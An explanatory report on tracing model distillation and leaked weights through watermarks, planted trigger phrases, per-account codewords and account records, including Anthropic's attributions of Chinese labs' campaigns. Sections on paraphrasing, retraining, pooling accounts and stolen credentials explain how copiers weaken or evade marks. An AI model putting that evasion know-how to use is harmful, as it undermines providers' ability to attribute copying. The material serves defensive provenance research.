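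Xu and colleagues trained surrogates with three billion weights on a larger teacher's answers to 7,473 school mathematics problems (GSM8K), 8,192 conversation prompts (OASST1) and 674 programming tasks (MBPP). On all three, an investigator without the surrogate's training data could detect the targeted marks more easily than ordinary green lists that reduced answer quality by the same amount. When the investigator could test with that data, the two methods did about equally well on MBPP. The targeted marks also kept their advantage on GSM8K when the surrogate's owner retrained all its weights instead of a small add-on.

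At equal teacher accuracy on GSM8K, *p* was 0.01 for the targeted marks and 0.09 for ordinary ones. Even 0.01 is far too weak to accuse one of many accounts. If every account had its own key and the firm accused every account with *p* at or below 0.01, it would accuse about 10,000 of every million innocent customers.

A stronger mark would lower *p* but also make the answers worse. Xu and colleagues expect providers to mark only traffic they suspect is being used for copying. That spares most honest customers, although a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing why. A surrogate may also learn from both marked and unmarked text, and the signal weakened as the unmarked share grew.

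### Marking text without changing the odds

*TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a watermark from Meta that leaves the model's probabilities unchanged and controls only the random draw that selects each token. It builds on an earlier method called Gumbel-max. The software uses a key and the last few tokens (three by default) to compute an apparently random number *R*ᵥ between 0 and 1 for each candidate token *v*. It then picks the token with the highest *R*ᵥ^(1/*p*ᵥ), where *p*ᵥ is the model's probability for *v*.

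Suppose "fine" has a probability of 0.6 and a random number of 0.5, and "small" has a probability of 0.4 and a random number of 0.7. The results are 0.31 and 0.41, so the software writes "small". Other keys would give different random numbers, and over all possible keys the software would write "fine" exactly 60% of the time. To look for the mark, the firm recalculates *R* for every token in a text and adds up −ln(1 − *R*). The sum averages 1 per token in unmarked text and more in marked text.

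With a single key, the same prompt always produces the same answer. TextSeal therefore uses a second key for a random 10% of tokens. Average accuracy on 12 benchmarks at the milder of two temperature settings was 70.6% with and without the mark. On HumanEval, a programming test, accuracy fell from 97.0% to 93.3%, although the paper's text describes the loss on code as one or two points. Sander and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to missing import lines. Human raters compared 6,000 pairs of answers in five languages. They preferred the marked answer 643 times, preferred the unmarked one 620 times, and rated the rest as ties.

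A surrogate trained on marked text picks up the mark, and an investigator with enough access can detect it very clearly. Sander and colleagues trained a surrogate on 2,352 marked mathematics solutions and detected the mark with a *p* of 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹⁰ by feeding the surrogate its own training examples and recording its top prediction at every position. The firm could take likely examples from its logs of what it sold to customer 37, but it would also need more access to the surrogate than a hosted service usually offers.

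### Finding the key through an API

According to *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, October 2026), Anthropic already uses marks of this type in the text of Claude models released since August 2026. The paper is about detecting a surrogate through its API alone. The API test from the 2024 work on radioactive text counts how often the suspect chooses tokens that the key favours, but it gathers evidence only where the suspect repeats word sequences from the teacher's text. *Watermark Basins* compares whole bodies of text instead.

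They take a small model, which they call a probe, and calculate how its weights would have to change to make a given text more likely. They average this gradient over the suspect's answers to 1,900 prompts. They do the same for the teacher's answers to 512 other prompts under the claimed key, and again under each of 999 decoy keys that the provider never used. Texts on the same subject have similar gradients whatever the key, so the method removes 100 directions in which the gradients of 43 unmarked models mostly vary. It then ranks all 1,000 keys by how closely the remainder of their gradients points the same way as the suspect's. The result is

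*p* = (1 + number of decoys that score at least as high as the claimed key)/(number of decoys + 1),

which is 1 in 1,000 if the claimed key comes first.

The paper's title refers to its finding that training on marked text shifts the surrogate's weights slightly in a direction specific to the key, into a region that Chang and colleagues call a basin. Moving the weights slightly back along that direction erases the mark, but ordinary changes to a model mostly move its weights in other directions.

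The investigator has to guess which task the surrogate was trained for and choose prompts to match. Surrogates that had learned mathematics from the teacher could be detected with mathematics prompts, but programming or chat prompts did little better than chance. Detection also depends heavily on how much of the training text was marked. With keys based on the last three tokens, detection was at chance when 10% or less of the text was marked, and above 90% when at least 75% was marked.

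### Planting a secret phrase

*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) puts a specific phrase into some reasoning traces, the worked steps that some models give before their final answer, instead of biasing the choice of every word. A second language model rewrites 10% of the traces and inserts a statement such as "x137 = 666" where it won't attract attention. A surrogate that has learned the phrase completes "x137 =" with "666".

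This works like a trigger in a marked classifier, except that the copier does the training. The rewriting also raised the teacher's accuracy on GSM8K from 88.8% to 91.0%, because the second model corrected some mistakes. The same teacher scored 67% under a setting that Xu and colleagues used to measure detection rates. The two papers tested different sets of GSM8K problems, but that doesn't explain such a large gap.

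A copier could probably find the phrase by searching for odd strings that recur in unrelated answers, because "x137" rarely appears in school mathematics problems. Ma and colleagues assume that the copier does not know the phrase. They tested a cruder defence, deleting the three tokens on each side of every equals sign, which left the mark readable and badly damaged the surrogate's performance at mathematics. A copier who found the phrase could delete far less text. Providers that hide their reasoning traces would have to put the phrase in the visible answer, where customers are more likely to notice it.

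### False alarms on innocent models

The table shows how often each method detected a surrogate and how often it flagged a model that had not learned from marked text. The first two rows are from GSM8K tests in which the teacher was about 67% accurate with either kind of mark.

| Method | What the test needs | Surrogates detected | Innocent models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary green list | Sampled next tokens | 24% | 0 of 100 |
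| Antidistillation fingerprinting | Sampled next tokens | 55% | 0 of 100 |
| TextSeal | The surrogate's predictions on its training text | One surrogate, with overwhelming evidence | Checked on a million human-written passages, not on models |
| 2024 API test, on TextSeal marks | About a million tokens of answers | 29%, 12% or 1% at *p* = 0.001, for keys based on one, two or three tokens | Not part of the control below |
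| Watermark Basins, on TextSeal marks | About a million tokens of answers | 79%, 66% or 45% on the same surrogates | 0 of 50 trained on the teacher's unmarked text |
| Trace rewriting | 5 short queries | 55% to 100%, depending on the surrogate | 0% |
| Trace rewriting | 20 short queries | 99% to 100% | 0% to 2% |

Ma and colleagues also tested green-list watermarks with the same small number of queries and detected nothing in two of three surrogate models. Using so few queries favours the phrase, because a slight bias toward green-list tokens takes thousands of tokens to measure.

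Zero false alarms among 100 innocent models shows only that the false-alarm rate is probably below 3%. To accuse one account among many, the firm has to rely on a mathematical limit on that rate, but both the Hoeffding bound and the ranking against decoys hold on average over randomly chosen keys, not for every key. Chang and colleagues tried each of their 1,000 keys on 129 sets of answers from unmarked models, with the limit set at 5%. The typical key gave false alarms in 4.3% of cases, but one key in 20 did so in 12% or more, and the worst in 23% to 26%. Chance explains part of the spread, since with so few tests per key, even a perfect method's worst key would probably reach about 13%. The rest suggests that some keys happen to match patterns common in the ordinary output of language models.

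A provider that uses a single key can test it on innocent models and replace it if it performs badly. If every account had its own key, the provider would have to do this for each key.

For trace rewriting, a better phrase might remove most false alarms. "666" is a fairly natural completion after an equals sign. A random six-digit number would come up by chance about once in a million queries if language models were equally likely to produce any digit.

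### A separate key for each account

If a firm marks every customer's text with the same key, the mark can show only that a model learned from the firm's outputs. To trace the model to a particular customer, the firm needs a separate key or codeword for each account.

Giving each account its own key adds little computation, because the software uses the key only when it draws a token, and all accounts can share the same model weights. Customer 52's key has no connection with the reports that customer 37 received, even if both sent identical notes, so the limit on false accusations still applies to customer 52. The exception is when customer 37's training set contains some of customer 52's reports, perhaps because customer 52 published them. The test would then correctly match customer 52's key, although customer 52 had no part in making the surrogate.

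The experiments by Chang and colleagues nearly test this idea. Each surrogate learned from text marked with a single key, and the method often picked that key out of 1,000. If each key had belonged to a different account, the method would often have identified the account. The identity of a source can therefore survive distillation, at least when all the training text comes from that source and the investigator tests the right subject.

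But ranking alone cannot support an accusation at a large provider, because some account always comes first, just as some digit does in TraMark. Preparing each key took about 27 minutes on one graphics processor, so the trillion keys needed to reach a *p* of 10⁻¹² would take about 51 million years of processor time.

The green-list test has no such floor. With a million accounts and an overall false accusation limit of 1 in a million, the limit for each account is 10⁻¹². If *d* is the tilt, meaning the green share minus γ, the formula from Xu and colleagues gives

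*n* = ln(10¹²)/(2*d*²) = 13.8/*d*².

A tilt of 0.05, or 55% green instead of 50%, takes about 5,500 independent samples, and a tilt of 0.02 takes about 34,500. The provider can check the same sampled tokens against every account's green lists, whereas DAWN needs separate queries for each account. The larger tilt requires about 5.5 billion checks, which a computer can do quickly.

Pooling text from several accounts steeply raises the number of samples needed. If *K* accounts contribute equal amounts of text and each account's tilt shrinks in proportion, the tilt becomes *d*/*K* and the number of samples needed grows with *K*². Starting from a tilt of 0.05, ten accounts need about 550,000 samples and 35 accounts need 6.8 million. With 24,000 accounts, the size of a campaign that a provider reported in 2026, the number exceeds 3 trillion.

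Chang and colleagues drew about 10 million tokens from each suspect. That many independent samples would be enough for up to 42 accounts at a starting tilt of 0.05, or 17 at 0.02. These figures may be optimistic, because the chance-level results for training sets with 10% marked text suggest that a small contribution can leave almost no readable trace, at least with that method and keys based on three tokens. Chang and colleagues diluted marked text with unmarked text, as did Xu and colleagues, so their results don't show how marks from many accounts would affect one another.

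As a compromise, the provider could use a common key for half of the tokens and the account's own key for the rest. Each key's tilt would be about half as strong and take four times as many samples to detect. Pooling outputs from several accounts would not weaken the common key's tilt, so the provider could still prove the copying when no single account stood out.

Secret phrases may survive pooling better, because a surrogate could learn many of them at once. Nasery and colleagues' experiments suggest that a model with eight billion weights can hold about 24,000 planted replies, but they trained the model specifically to memorise them. Ma and colleagues tested one phrase at a time, and the phrase they planted appeared in about 520 of their GSM8K training traces. In the 24,000-account campaign, a 10% marking rate would put each account's phrase in only about 67 answers.

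### Codewords for pooled text

Giving every account its own key makes routine checks of where a text came from too slow, because the provider would have to try every user's key on every text. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach, 2024) notes that ChatGPT reportedly had more than 180 million monthly users. Its scheme instead combines a small set of shared keys.

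A provider can give each of a million accounts a different 20-digit binary number. It makes two keys for each digit position, one for 0 and one for 1, or 40 keys in all. It then marks each account's text with the keys that match the account's number. If the number begins 0, 1, 1, the provider uses the "0" key for the first position and the "1" keys for the next two. To identify the source of a text, the provider tests 40 keys instead of a million and reads the account's number from the keys it detects.

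Suppose customers 37 and 38 combine their reports into one document. Where their digits agree, the document contains a mark from only one of the two keys. Where their digits differ, it may contain marks from both, and the customers can delete passages until one or both marks disappear. But they can't add a mark from a key that was not used on either customer's reports, because they can't tell marked text from unmarked text. The marking assumption therefore rests on cryptography here, whereas merged classifiers only tend to satisfy it.

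Plain serial numbers would still fail, since mixing the digits of two accounts can produce the number of a third. Cohen and colleagues therefore use a fingerprinting code, from the same family as the Tardos codes, that also tolerates missing digits. They prove that the provider can identify at least one member of a group of up to *c* colluders while almost never accusing an innocent user. Unlike previous proofs, theirs covers users who refine their prompts after seeing earlier answers.

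The amount of text needed to trace *c* colluders among *n* users grows in proportion to *c*² log²(*c*) log(*n*). Going from two colluders to six multiplies it by about 60. Tracing colluders also requires checking every user's codeword, so the saving in time is smaller than for a lone user. A text too short to identify anyone can still show that the provider's model wrote it.

The proof covers only text that still closely resembles enough passages of the model's own output, so it does not cover the new text that a surrogate writes. The codeword may also be harder to recover from a surrogate than a separate key would be. If an account's text is spread evenly over 20 keys and the tilt shrinks in proportion, each key has a twentieth of the tilt. Combining the evidence from all 20 would then take at least 20 times as many samples as a separate key, or about 110,000 instead of 5,500. In practice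 it would take more, because an innocent account shares about half of its digits with the guilty one, and the evidence from those digits raises the innocent account's score too.

Separate keys therefore look better for investigating a suspected surrogate, because the provider does this rarely and checking a million keys against the same few thousand tokens takes little compute. Codewords are more useful for tracing text that people copy and publish.

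### Rewriting the text before training

Customer 37 can weaken all of these marks by having another language model paraphrase the reports before training on them, because that model chooses the new wording without the firm's key. Chang and colleagues tested three strengths of paraphrasing on mathematics solutions. With mild paraphrasing, their method detected 90% to 100% of surrogates at a 5% false alarm limit. With moderate paraphrasing, it detected 5% to 33%, depending on how many preceding tokens the key used. The surrogates were more accurate on GSM8K when trained on paraphrased text, scoring above 77% at every strength, compared with 68% to 69% without paraphrasing.

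Ma and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about their secret phrases. Paraphrasing made the phrase easier to detect and the surrogate less accurate, and they argue that any rewriting strong enough to hide the mark also destroys the reasoning the copier wants. However, they used Parrot, a paraphrasing tool from 2021. Chang and colleagues' results suggest that a newer language model can reword solutions without harming them, and such a model might well leave out a stray "x137 = 666" if instructed to keep only relevant steps.

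Further training on other material can also hide a mark. When Chang and colleagues trained marked surrogates on 1,900 unmarked programming and science examples, the detection rate fell to 3–6% at a 5% false-positive limit, about what chance would give, while accuracy on GSM8K rose slightly. The marks stayed fully detectable at the same limit after either reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, or storing the weights as 8-bit numbers.

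Some of the evidence remains in the weights after moderate rewriting of the training text. The 2024 test for models with open weights detected 87% to 100% of those surrogates when the investigator fed them the rewritten text they were trained on. It detected only 53% to 55% when the investigator used the teacher's original text, which is the version in the firm's logs.

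## From a matched account to a responsible party

Suppose a suspect service matches customer 37's codeword so closely that an innocent customer's codeword would have less than a one in a million chance of matching as well. The firm then has strong evidence that the suspect model descends from the copy it issued to customer 37's account. If the model is a surrogate, the evidence instead traces it to the answers that the account received. Neither result shows who passed on the copy or the answers.

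A copy stolen from customer 37 carries the same codeword as one that customer 37 sold, so a match is equally likely in either case and cannot show which happened. If four in five leaks are deliberate and the rest are thefts, a perfect match leaves an 80% chance that customer 37 leaked the copy on purpose. Sending more triggers would make a chance match less likely, but it would not change the 80%.

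### Who else could be behind the account

Stolen credentials can make an innocent customer look responsible for a leak. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes criminals who stole API keys, the passwords that software uses to reach a model, from their victims' software suppliers. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anyone who traced that traffic by account alone would have blamed the victim.

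Other accounts do not belong to anyone who can be held responsible. The proxy services that resell Claude, Anthropic's language model, open thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen payment cards. Tracing one of these accounts may lead to an invented person or to the owner of a stolen card.

A reseller can also serve many clients through one login. Anthropic investigated one account and found that it served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who together exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. If one of them had trained a surrogate, a mark tied to the account could not have shown which one.

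Some resellers save their users' conversations and sell them. Anthropic found that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, had bought such transcripts for training. A mark in the resulting model would lead to the reseller's account, and SenseTime could have obtained the text without opening an account.

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and passed off the answers as Kimi's. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests in ten days, sent through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. A Kimi customer who published one of those answers would have published Claude's text and any mark in it.

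A licence can avoid some of these questions by making customer 37 responsible for keeping its copy safe. The firm could then claim damages for a stolen copy without proving intent. It would still need other evidence, such as payments, messages or download records, before accusing anyone of selling the model.

### When the provider is the source

The firm itself could have leaked customer 37's copy, because it either holds that copy or can recreate it from the model and the codebook. Any employee with access to both could also recreate it. Karim, Raichur and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *ZK-Trace* that their scheme cannot distinguish a leak by the server from a leak by the recipient of the same copy.

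A dishonest firm could also frame customer 52 without leaking anything, by entering a rival classifier's answers in the codebook as customer 52's codeword. DAWN's remedy of registering a hash of the marks in advance works here too. If the firm registers a separate hash for each customer before delivery, it can later prove to a judge what customer 52's codeword was without revealing anyone else's.

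Customer 52 could sign a hash of the file on delivery, because registration does not prove which file the customer received. A judge could then check that the signed file gives the registered answers. But these records cannot protect customer 52 if the firm itself leaks that file.

Registration also doesn't stop fraud prepared in advance, as the false claims against DAWN showed. In *Preventing Watermark Forging Attacks in a MLaaS Environment*, Lounici, Njeh and colleagues describe how this could happen on a marketplace where owners register their models and triggers. A fraudster registers ordinary images with their correct labels as its "secret" triggers. Any competent model that someone else registers later will give the same labels, so the fraudster can claim to own it.

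Their remedy is to compare each new model with an unmarked baseline that the marketplace keeps. If the two models agree on 20% of random inputs but on 40% of the supposed triggers, the ratio is 2, and the marketplace can refuse to register triggers with a ratio that high. It can run this check on encrypted triggers without seeing them. A judge could similarly test customer 52's codeword on unrelated weld classifiers, which should match it only about 10% of the time if all ten labels are equally likely.

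To frame customer 52, a pirate would need that customer's answers to the triggers, and could then fine-tune its own copy to give them. The limit on false accusations no longer holds once an innocent customer's answers leak, so the firm should keep the codebook secret even during a dispute and show a judge only the entries the case requires.

### Proving who holds a credential

ZK-Trace, published in September 2026, deals with a pirate who copies somebody else's mark. Karim and colleagues designed it for stations that detect jamming of satellite-navigation signals. The stations train a shared classifier, and any of them could leak its copy. Each station has a public 128-bit codeword that shows its contribution to the shared model. An impostor can plant this public codeword in another model, so each station also has a secret credential that it can prove it holds without revealing it.

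The credential consists of two secret lists of bits, *s* and *e*. The station publishes a table of bits *A* and the result

*y* = *As* ⊕ *e*,

where ⊕ adds bits without carrying, so that 1 ⊕ 1 = 0. Without *e*, anyone could find *s* by solving ordinary linear equations. The errors that *e* introduces turn this into a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable at the size used.

To prove that it knows *s* and *e*, the station scrambles them with fresh random values and commits to three results. A hash function then selects two of the three for the station to reveal. Two are enough to check the station's work but reveal nothing about the secrets. An impostor can prepare results that pass for two of the three possible selections, so it passes a round with probability 2/3. ZK-Trace uses 331 rounds, and an impostor would pass them all with a probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁵⁹. Even with a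 billion billion attempts, its chance of succeeding would be only about 5 × 10⁻⁴¹.

The hash also covers the complete model file, so nobody can reuse a proof made for one model in a dispute over another. A valid proof shows that the claimant holds the registered credential, but not that the claimant trained or leaked the model. Karim and colleagues stress that a station cannot clear itself of a leak by presenting such a proof.

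To trace leaks, the operator puts a different secret Tardos codeword into each station's copy. The tracing program uses the bits it recovers to calculate an upper limit on the chance that any innocent station would score as high. If the limit is above the permitted error rate, the program reports the result only as a lead. In tests with ten stations and a permitted rate of 1 in 1,000 per investigation, it traced all 160 single copies and 712 of 720 averages of two copies, and never named an innocent station.

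The investigator needs the suspect model's weights or internal signals, so the scheme doesn't work through an API that returns only labels. The codewords in the weights disappeared when a leaker trained a new network from the copy. Codewords in the internal signals survived only if the new network learned to imitate those signals, not just the copy's outputs. These codewords lowered the copies' accuracy by 4.8 percentage points on satellite signals and 6.1 on ordinary photographs.

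### Sales in which the provider never sees the marked copy

Birgit Pfitzmann and Matthias Schunter proposed a solution to leaks by the seller in 1996. If only the buyer ever has the marked copy, then a pirated copy with that mark cannot have come from the seller. They called this asymmetric fingerprinting. In 2001 Nasir Memon and Ping Wah Wong published a protocol of this type for images. Applied to the weld classifier, it would work as follows:

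1. A trusted authority creates a random mark for customer 37, encrypts it with customer 37's public key and signs it.
2. The firm shuffles the encrypted numbers into a secret order, so that customer 37 cannot simply subtract the mark later.
3. The firm encrypts its weights with the same public key and adds the mark to them without decrypting either.
4. Customer 37 decrypts the result and has a marked classifier that the firm has never seen.

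Step 3 needs encryption that allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. In some schemes, multiplying two encrypted numbers gives the encryption of their sum: *E*(*w*) × *E*(*m*) = *E*(*w* + *m*). The firm also adds its own mark, so that when it finds a pirated copy, it knows which customer's sealed mark to ask a judge to check.

Encrypting every weight of a large model would be cumbersome. In Paillier encryption, a common scheme of this kind, each number takes 512 bytes with a 2,048-bit key, so a model with seven billion weights would grow from 14 gigabytes to about 3.6 terabytes. The firm could instead mark and encrypt just one layer. In Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González's digit classifier, the 73,728 weights that hold the companion mark would take up only about 38 megabytes when encrypted.

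The mark would still be in the weights, which the firm cannot inspect through a pirate's website. To plant trigger answers with this protocol, the firm would have to train the network while it was encrypted, which takes far more computation. The protocol also doesn't suit API access, because the provider generates the answers and so sees them. It cannot help customer 37 if a thief takes the marked copy from the customer's computers.

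### Letting a judge repeat the test

A judge may want to check an accusation without relying on the firm's word. Pfitzmann pointed out in 1996 that this is awkward if only the accuser can run the test, because the accuser has to reveal the tracing secret to prove the result. Zhandry discusses schemes with public tracing, where anyone can test a pirate decoder using only public information, so the judge can rerun the test. Public tracing may also deter leaks better, because a scheme can embed a subscriber's bank account number in the subscriber's key, and few subscribers would give such a key to a pirate.

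Zhandry shows that public tracing through queries puts honest users' privacy at risk. In the design that the paper builds on, each key contains an identity number and decrypts a test message with the number *z* only if the identity is larger than *z*. Someone can find the identity by repeatedly halving the range of possible numbers, which takes about 20 steps for a million possible identities.

An attacker can learn the identity embedded in an honest user's key over a network. Zhandry's example is a group of dissidents who share an encrypted chat and embed their identities in their keys in case one of them turns traitor. Government agents could post test messages, see who responds, and work out the identities without obtaining a key.

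The other problem is that a malicious member could send the group one message that different people decrypt differently. Tracing works because keys behave differently on certain inputs, and public tracing lets anyone find those inputs. Some cryptographic protocols fail if participants cannot rely on having received the same message.

Zhandry proves that no public scheme that traces only through queries can avoid either problem. He instead proposes inspecting the decoder's code, using special functions that reveal the identity in their code but not in their answers. This solves the privacy problem. Zhandry also achieves consistency, but only when the number of colluders has a fixed limit, and describes the constructions as inefficient.

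The weld-inspection firm would face the same problems if it published its triggers and codebook so that anyone could check an accusation. A competitor could query customer 52's legitimate inspection website and find out which licence it uses. A contractor could look for photographs that its own copy labels "sound" and its client's copy labels "crack". The firm would do better to disclose the relevant triggers confidentially to a court-appointed expert and stop using them afterwards. Customers would then have to trust the expert instead of checking for themselves.

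### What honest customers give up

Giving each account its own text watermark lets the provider trace a customer's published writing back to them. Suppose customer 52 uses the provider's language model to draft an anonymous complaint about unsafe welds at a shipyard. The provider could identify the author by testing the complaint against every account's key. A court could also identify the author by ordering the provider to run the test, and a thief could do so by stealing the keys.

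Honest customers are much easier to trace this way than copiers, because text straight from the marked model shows the full tilt towards green tokens, while a surrogate inherits only a faint one. If 75% of the text's tokens are green instead of 50%, the Hoeffding formula shows that about 220 independent tokens, less than a page of text, are enough to identify one account among a million with an overall false accusation limit of 1 in a million. A surrogate with a tilt of five percentage points requires about 5,500.

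A provider could reduce this exposure by using one common key for ordinary traffic and separate keys only for accounts it suspects of copying. It could also divide each key between two organisations so that neither could identify a writer alone, or delete old keys, although deletion would prevent it from tracing a surrogate that appears later.

Investigating accounts without watermarks can also intrude on people's privacy, because it can involve reading what they wrote. Anthropic's September report describes surveillance data about one person sent by a Kimi user, and internal code and live credentials sent by an engineer. Both users believed they were sending this material to Kimi. Anthropic also says its systems can require identity verification when they detect possible abuse. This makes false accounts harder to open, but some honest customers have to hand over more personal information.

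### How Anthropic attributed copying to laboratories

The main public example of tracing through an API is in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026). Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

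Anthropic did not sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories used proxy services. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed copying traffic with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, another took its place.

To identify the laboratories, Anthropic compared internet addresses, request metadata (the technical details that accompany a query) and the infrastructure behind the traffic. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic and shared payment methods, and Anthropic used metadata to trace them to specific researchers. For Moonshot, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff.

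Anthropic also compared the timing of the traffic with MiniMax's public product plans. It detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

In the post, Anthropic said it had built "behavioral fingerprinting" systems, but these recognise patterns in incoming traffic. It did not mention a mark recovered from a suspect model. It may have had none to look for, since Chang and colleagues date Anthropic's text watermarks to models released from August 2026.

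If Anthropic has described these records accurately, they are good evidence of who sent the queries, but weaker evidence that the answers were used to train a particular model. A laboratory might collect answers to compare with its own model's, or train on them and discard the resulting model. The type of prompt can help narrow down the purpose. DeepSeek's prompts, for example, asked Claude to write out step by step the reasoning behind finished answers, which is more useful for training than for ordinary work.

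The September report describes campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories, including the three from February. The largest was Alibaba's, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July. At its peak, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly three million exchanges a day. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. Anthropic says it now tries to attribute proxy traffic to an organisation before acting, instead of banning accounts one at a time.

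The report also accuses MiniMax of setting up a reseller through a shell company with no obvious links to it. The service sold access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, so Anthropic inferred that its purpose was to collect conversations for training. Its customers would have had no easy way to know who ran it.

### Buying from the reseller

A provider can look for a reseller's accounts by buying access from the reseller, sending unusual questions, and searching its own logs for them. It can also compare each answer it receives with the logged answer to confirm that the reseller passed on the model's reply.

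Anthropic did not include test purchases among the methods it listed in February, so it is uncertain how well they work in practice. A large pool of accounts would make them slow. If a reseller sends each question through one of 20,000 accounts at random, the provider needs about 13,900 questions to find half of the accounts and about 210,000 to find them all. The provider could stop much earlier and use the first accounts it finds to look for others with the same payment cards, addresses or timing.

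The reseller could reword each question, which might hide an odd phrase but should leave an unusual subject recognisable. It could also refuse new customers or send their first questions to a different model. A successful test shows only that the account carries resold traffic, not who the other buyers are or whether any of them is training a surrogate. If the reseller is using a stolen key, closing the account also cuts off the company whose key was stolen.

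### What others reported and how the accused replied

Other American developers made similar accusations. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from American models and had used third-party routers to hide where their requests came from. Google described attempts to copy its Gemini models, including one that involved 100,000 queries, according to Lawfare. These accounts also describe how people used the services, not watermarks found in the resulting models.

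TechInformed reported that none of the three laboratories accused in February had responded publicly. Anthropic first accused Alibaba in June, in a letter to US lawmakers. Lawfare gives the letter's figures as 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports that Alibaba did not respond to a request for comment from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. It quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic later accused too. Tian said that distillation was a widely used technique and that Anthropic wanted to hold back Chinese competitors.

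The dispute grew in July, after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model. *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reported that the White House official Michael Kratsios had accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation from Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model. The same newspaper's next article, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026), reported researchers' objection that there was no evidence for the claim.

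On 27 July, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce replied in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) that the accusations lacked "any actual evidence" and had no legal backing. The spokesperson also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and that the accusers had ignored how soon Chinese models followed American ones. That short gap limits how much a laboratory could have copied from a new model, but it doesn't rule out copying, because a laboratory can start collecting answers within a day of a release, as Anthropic says MiniMax did.

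In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named six companies and repeated the claim that Moonshot had used Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's report from the same month gives this claim little support. Anthropic says only one of its distillation cases involved Fable or the related Mythos models. It describes another laboratory, Zhipu, trying to copy Fable's hacking abilities and giving up, and says the vast majority of the requests Moonshot forwarded for its customers over ten days went to the older Opus models.

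The agencies also mistakenly include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models they say DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025. Those models came out in August and September 2025. The mistake does not disprove the accusation, but it is a reason to want the underlying evidence. Anthropic's February post gives totals and descriptions without the logs behind them, so outsiders cannot reproduce its attributions. They could test for a mark if one had been registered in advance.

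### What each kind of evidence is worth in law

The evidence a provider needs depends on the legal claim. Just Security argues for sanctions, starting with the US Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it. To list a company, the government needs only "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", and Just Security says the published account records meet that standard. A watermark match would strengthen the case but is not necessary.

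Criminal charges would be harder. A match could support a charge of stealing trade secrets by helping to show that a model had learned from the provider's answers, but Just Security notes that it is unclear whether such answers count as trade secrets. A charge of unauthorised computer access may fit better, because the laboratories allegedly used fraudulent credentials. The account records would then be the main evidence, and a match would add little. Just Security also expects indictments against people in China to be difficult to enforce.

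A breach-of-contract claim is simplest against the customer who accepted the provider's terms. It may fail against a laboratory that bought transcripts from a reseller and never agreed to those terms. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether a watermark match can identify who copied a model.

The table compares account records with marks recovered from a suspect model.

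| Question | Account records | Recovered marks |
|---|---|---|
| Who sent the queries? | Addresses, payments and metadata can identify an organisation, but stolen or shared accounts can mislead | A mark identifies only the account that received the copy or answers |
| Did a model learn from the answers? | Prompts and timing give indirect evidence | A match gives direct evidence, if the mark survived training |
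| What if a reseller sold the transcripts? | The logs show the reseller but may not show the buyer | A match shows that the buyer's model learned from the reseller's traffic |
| What if the copier used many accounts? | Shared payments and timing can link the accounts | Separate marks weaken one another, while a common mark survives but names no account |
| What about a leaked copy of the weights? | The logs show who received the file, but every customer received one | A customer fingerprint shows whose copy it was |
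| Can an outsider check the result? | Only if the provider discloses private logs | A judge can repeat the test if the provider registered the mark in advance |

### Marking a group of accounts

A provider could use account records to decide which accounts get which mark. If it suspected that 5,000 accounts belonged to one campaign, it could mark all their answers with the same key, so that the accounts would strengthen one another's signal instead of diluting it. A later match would show that a model had learned from the campaign's traffic, and the records would provide evidence of who had run the campaign. The provider would also not have to put separate marks in ordinary customers' writing.

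The US agencies recommend something similar, but to make the answers less useful for training. They advise companies to subtly change the answers they give suspected copiers. A provider could instead make changes that serve as a mark. The agencies also warn that the laboratories check the quality of the answers they collect to detect countermeasures, so the mark would have to reduce quality very little.

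The provider would have to recognise the campaign early, because it cannot mark answers it has already sold. Detection may also fail if marked answers make up only a small part of the surrogate's training text, as in Chang and colleagues' tests with 10% or less. A group of accounts may not belong to a single copier. Some of the accounts that Anthropic linked to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a key assigned to that group could end up in all three companies' models.
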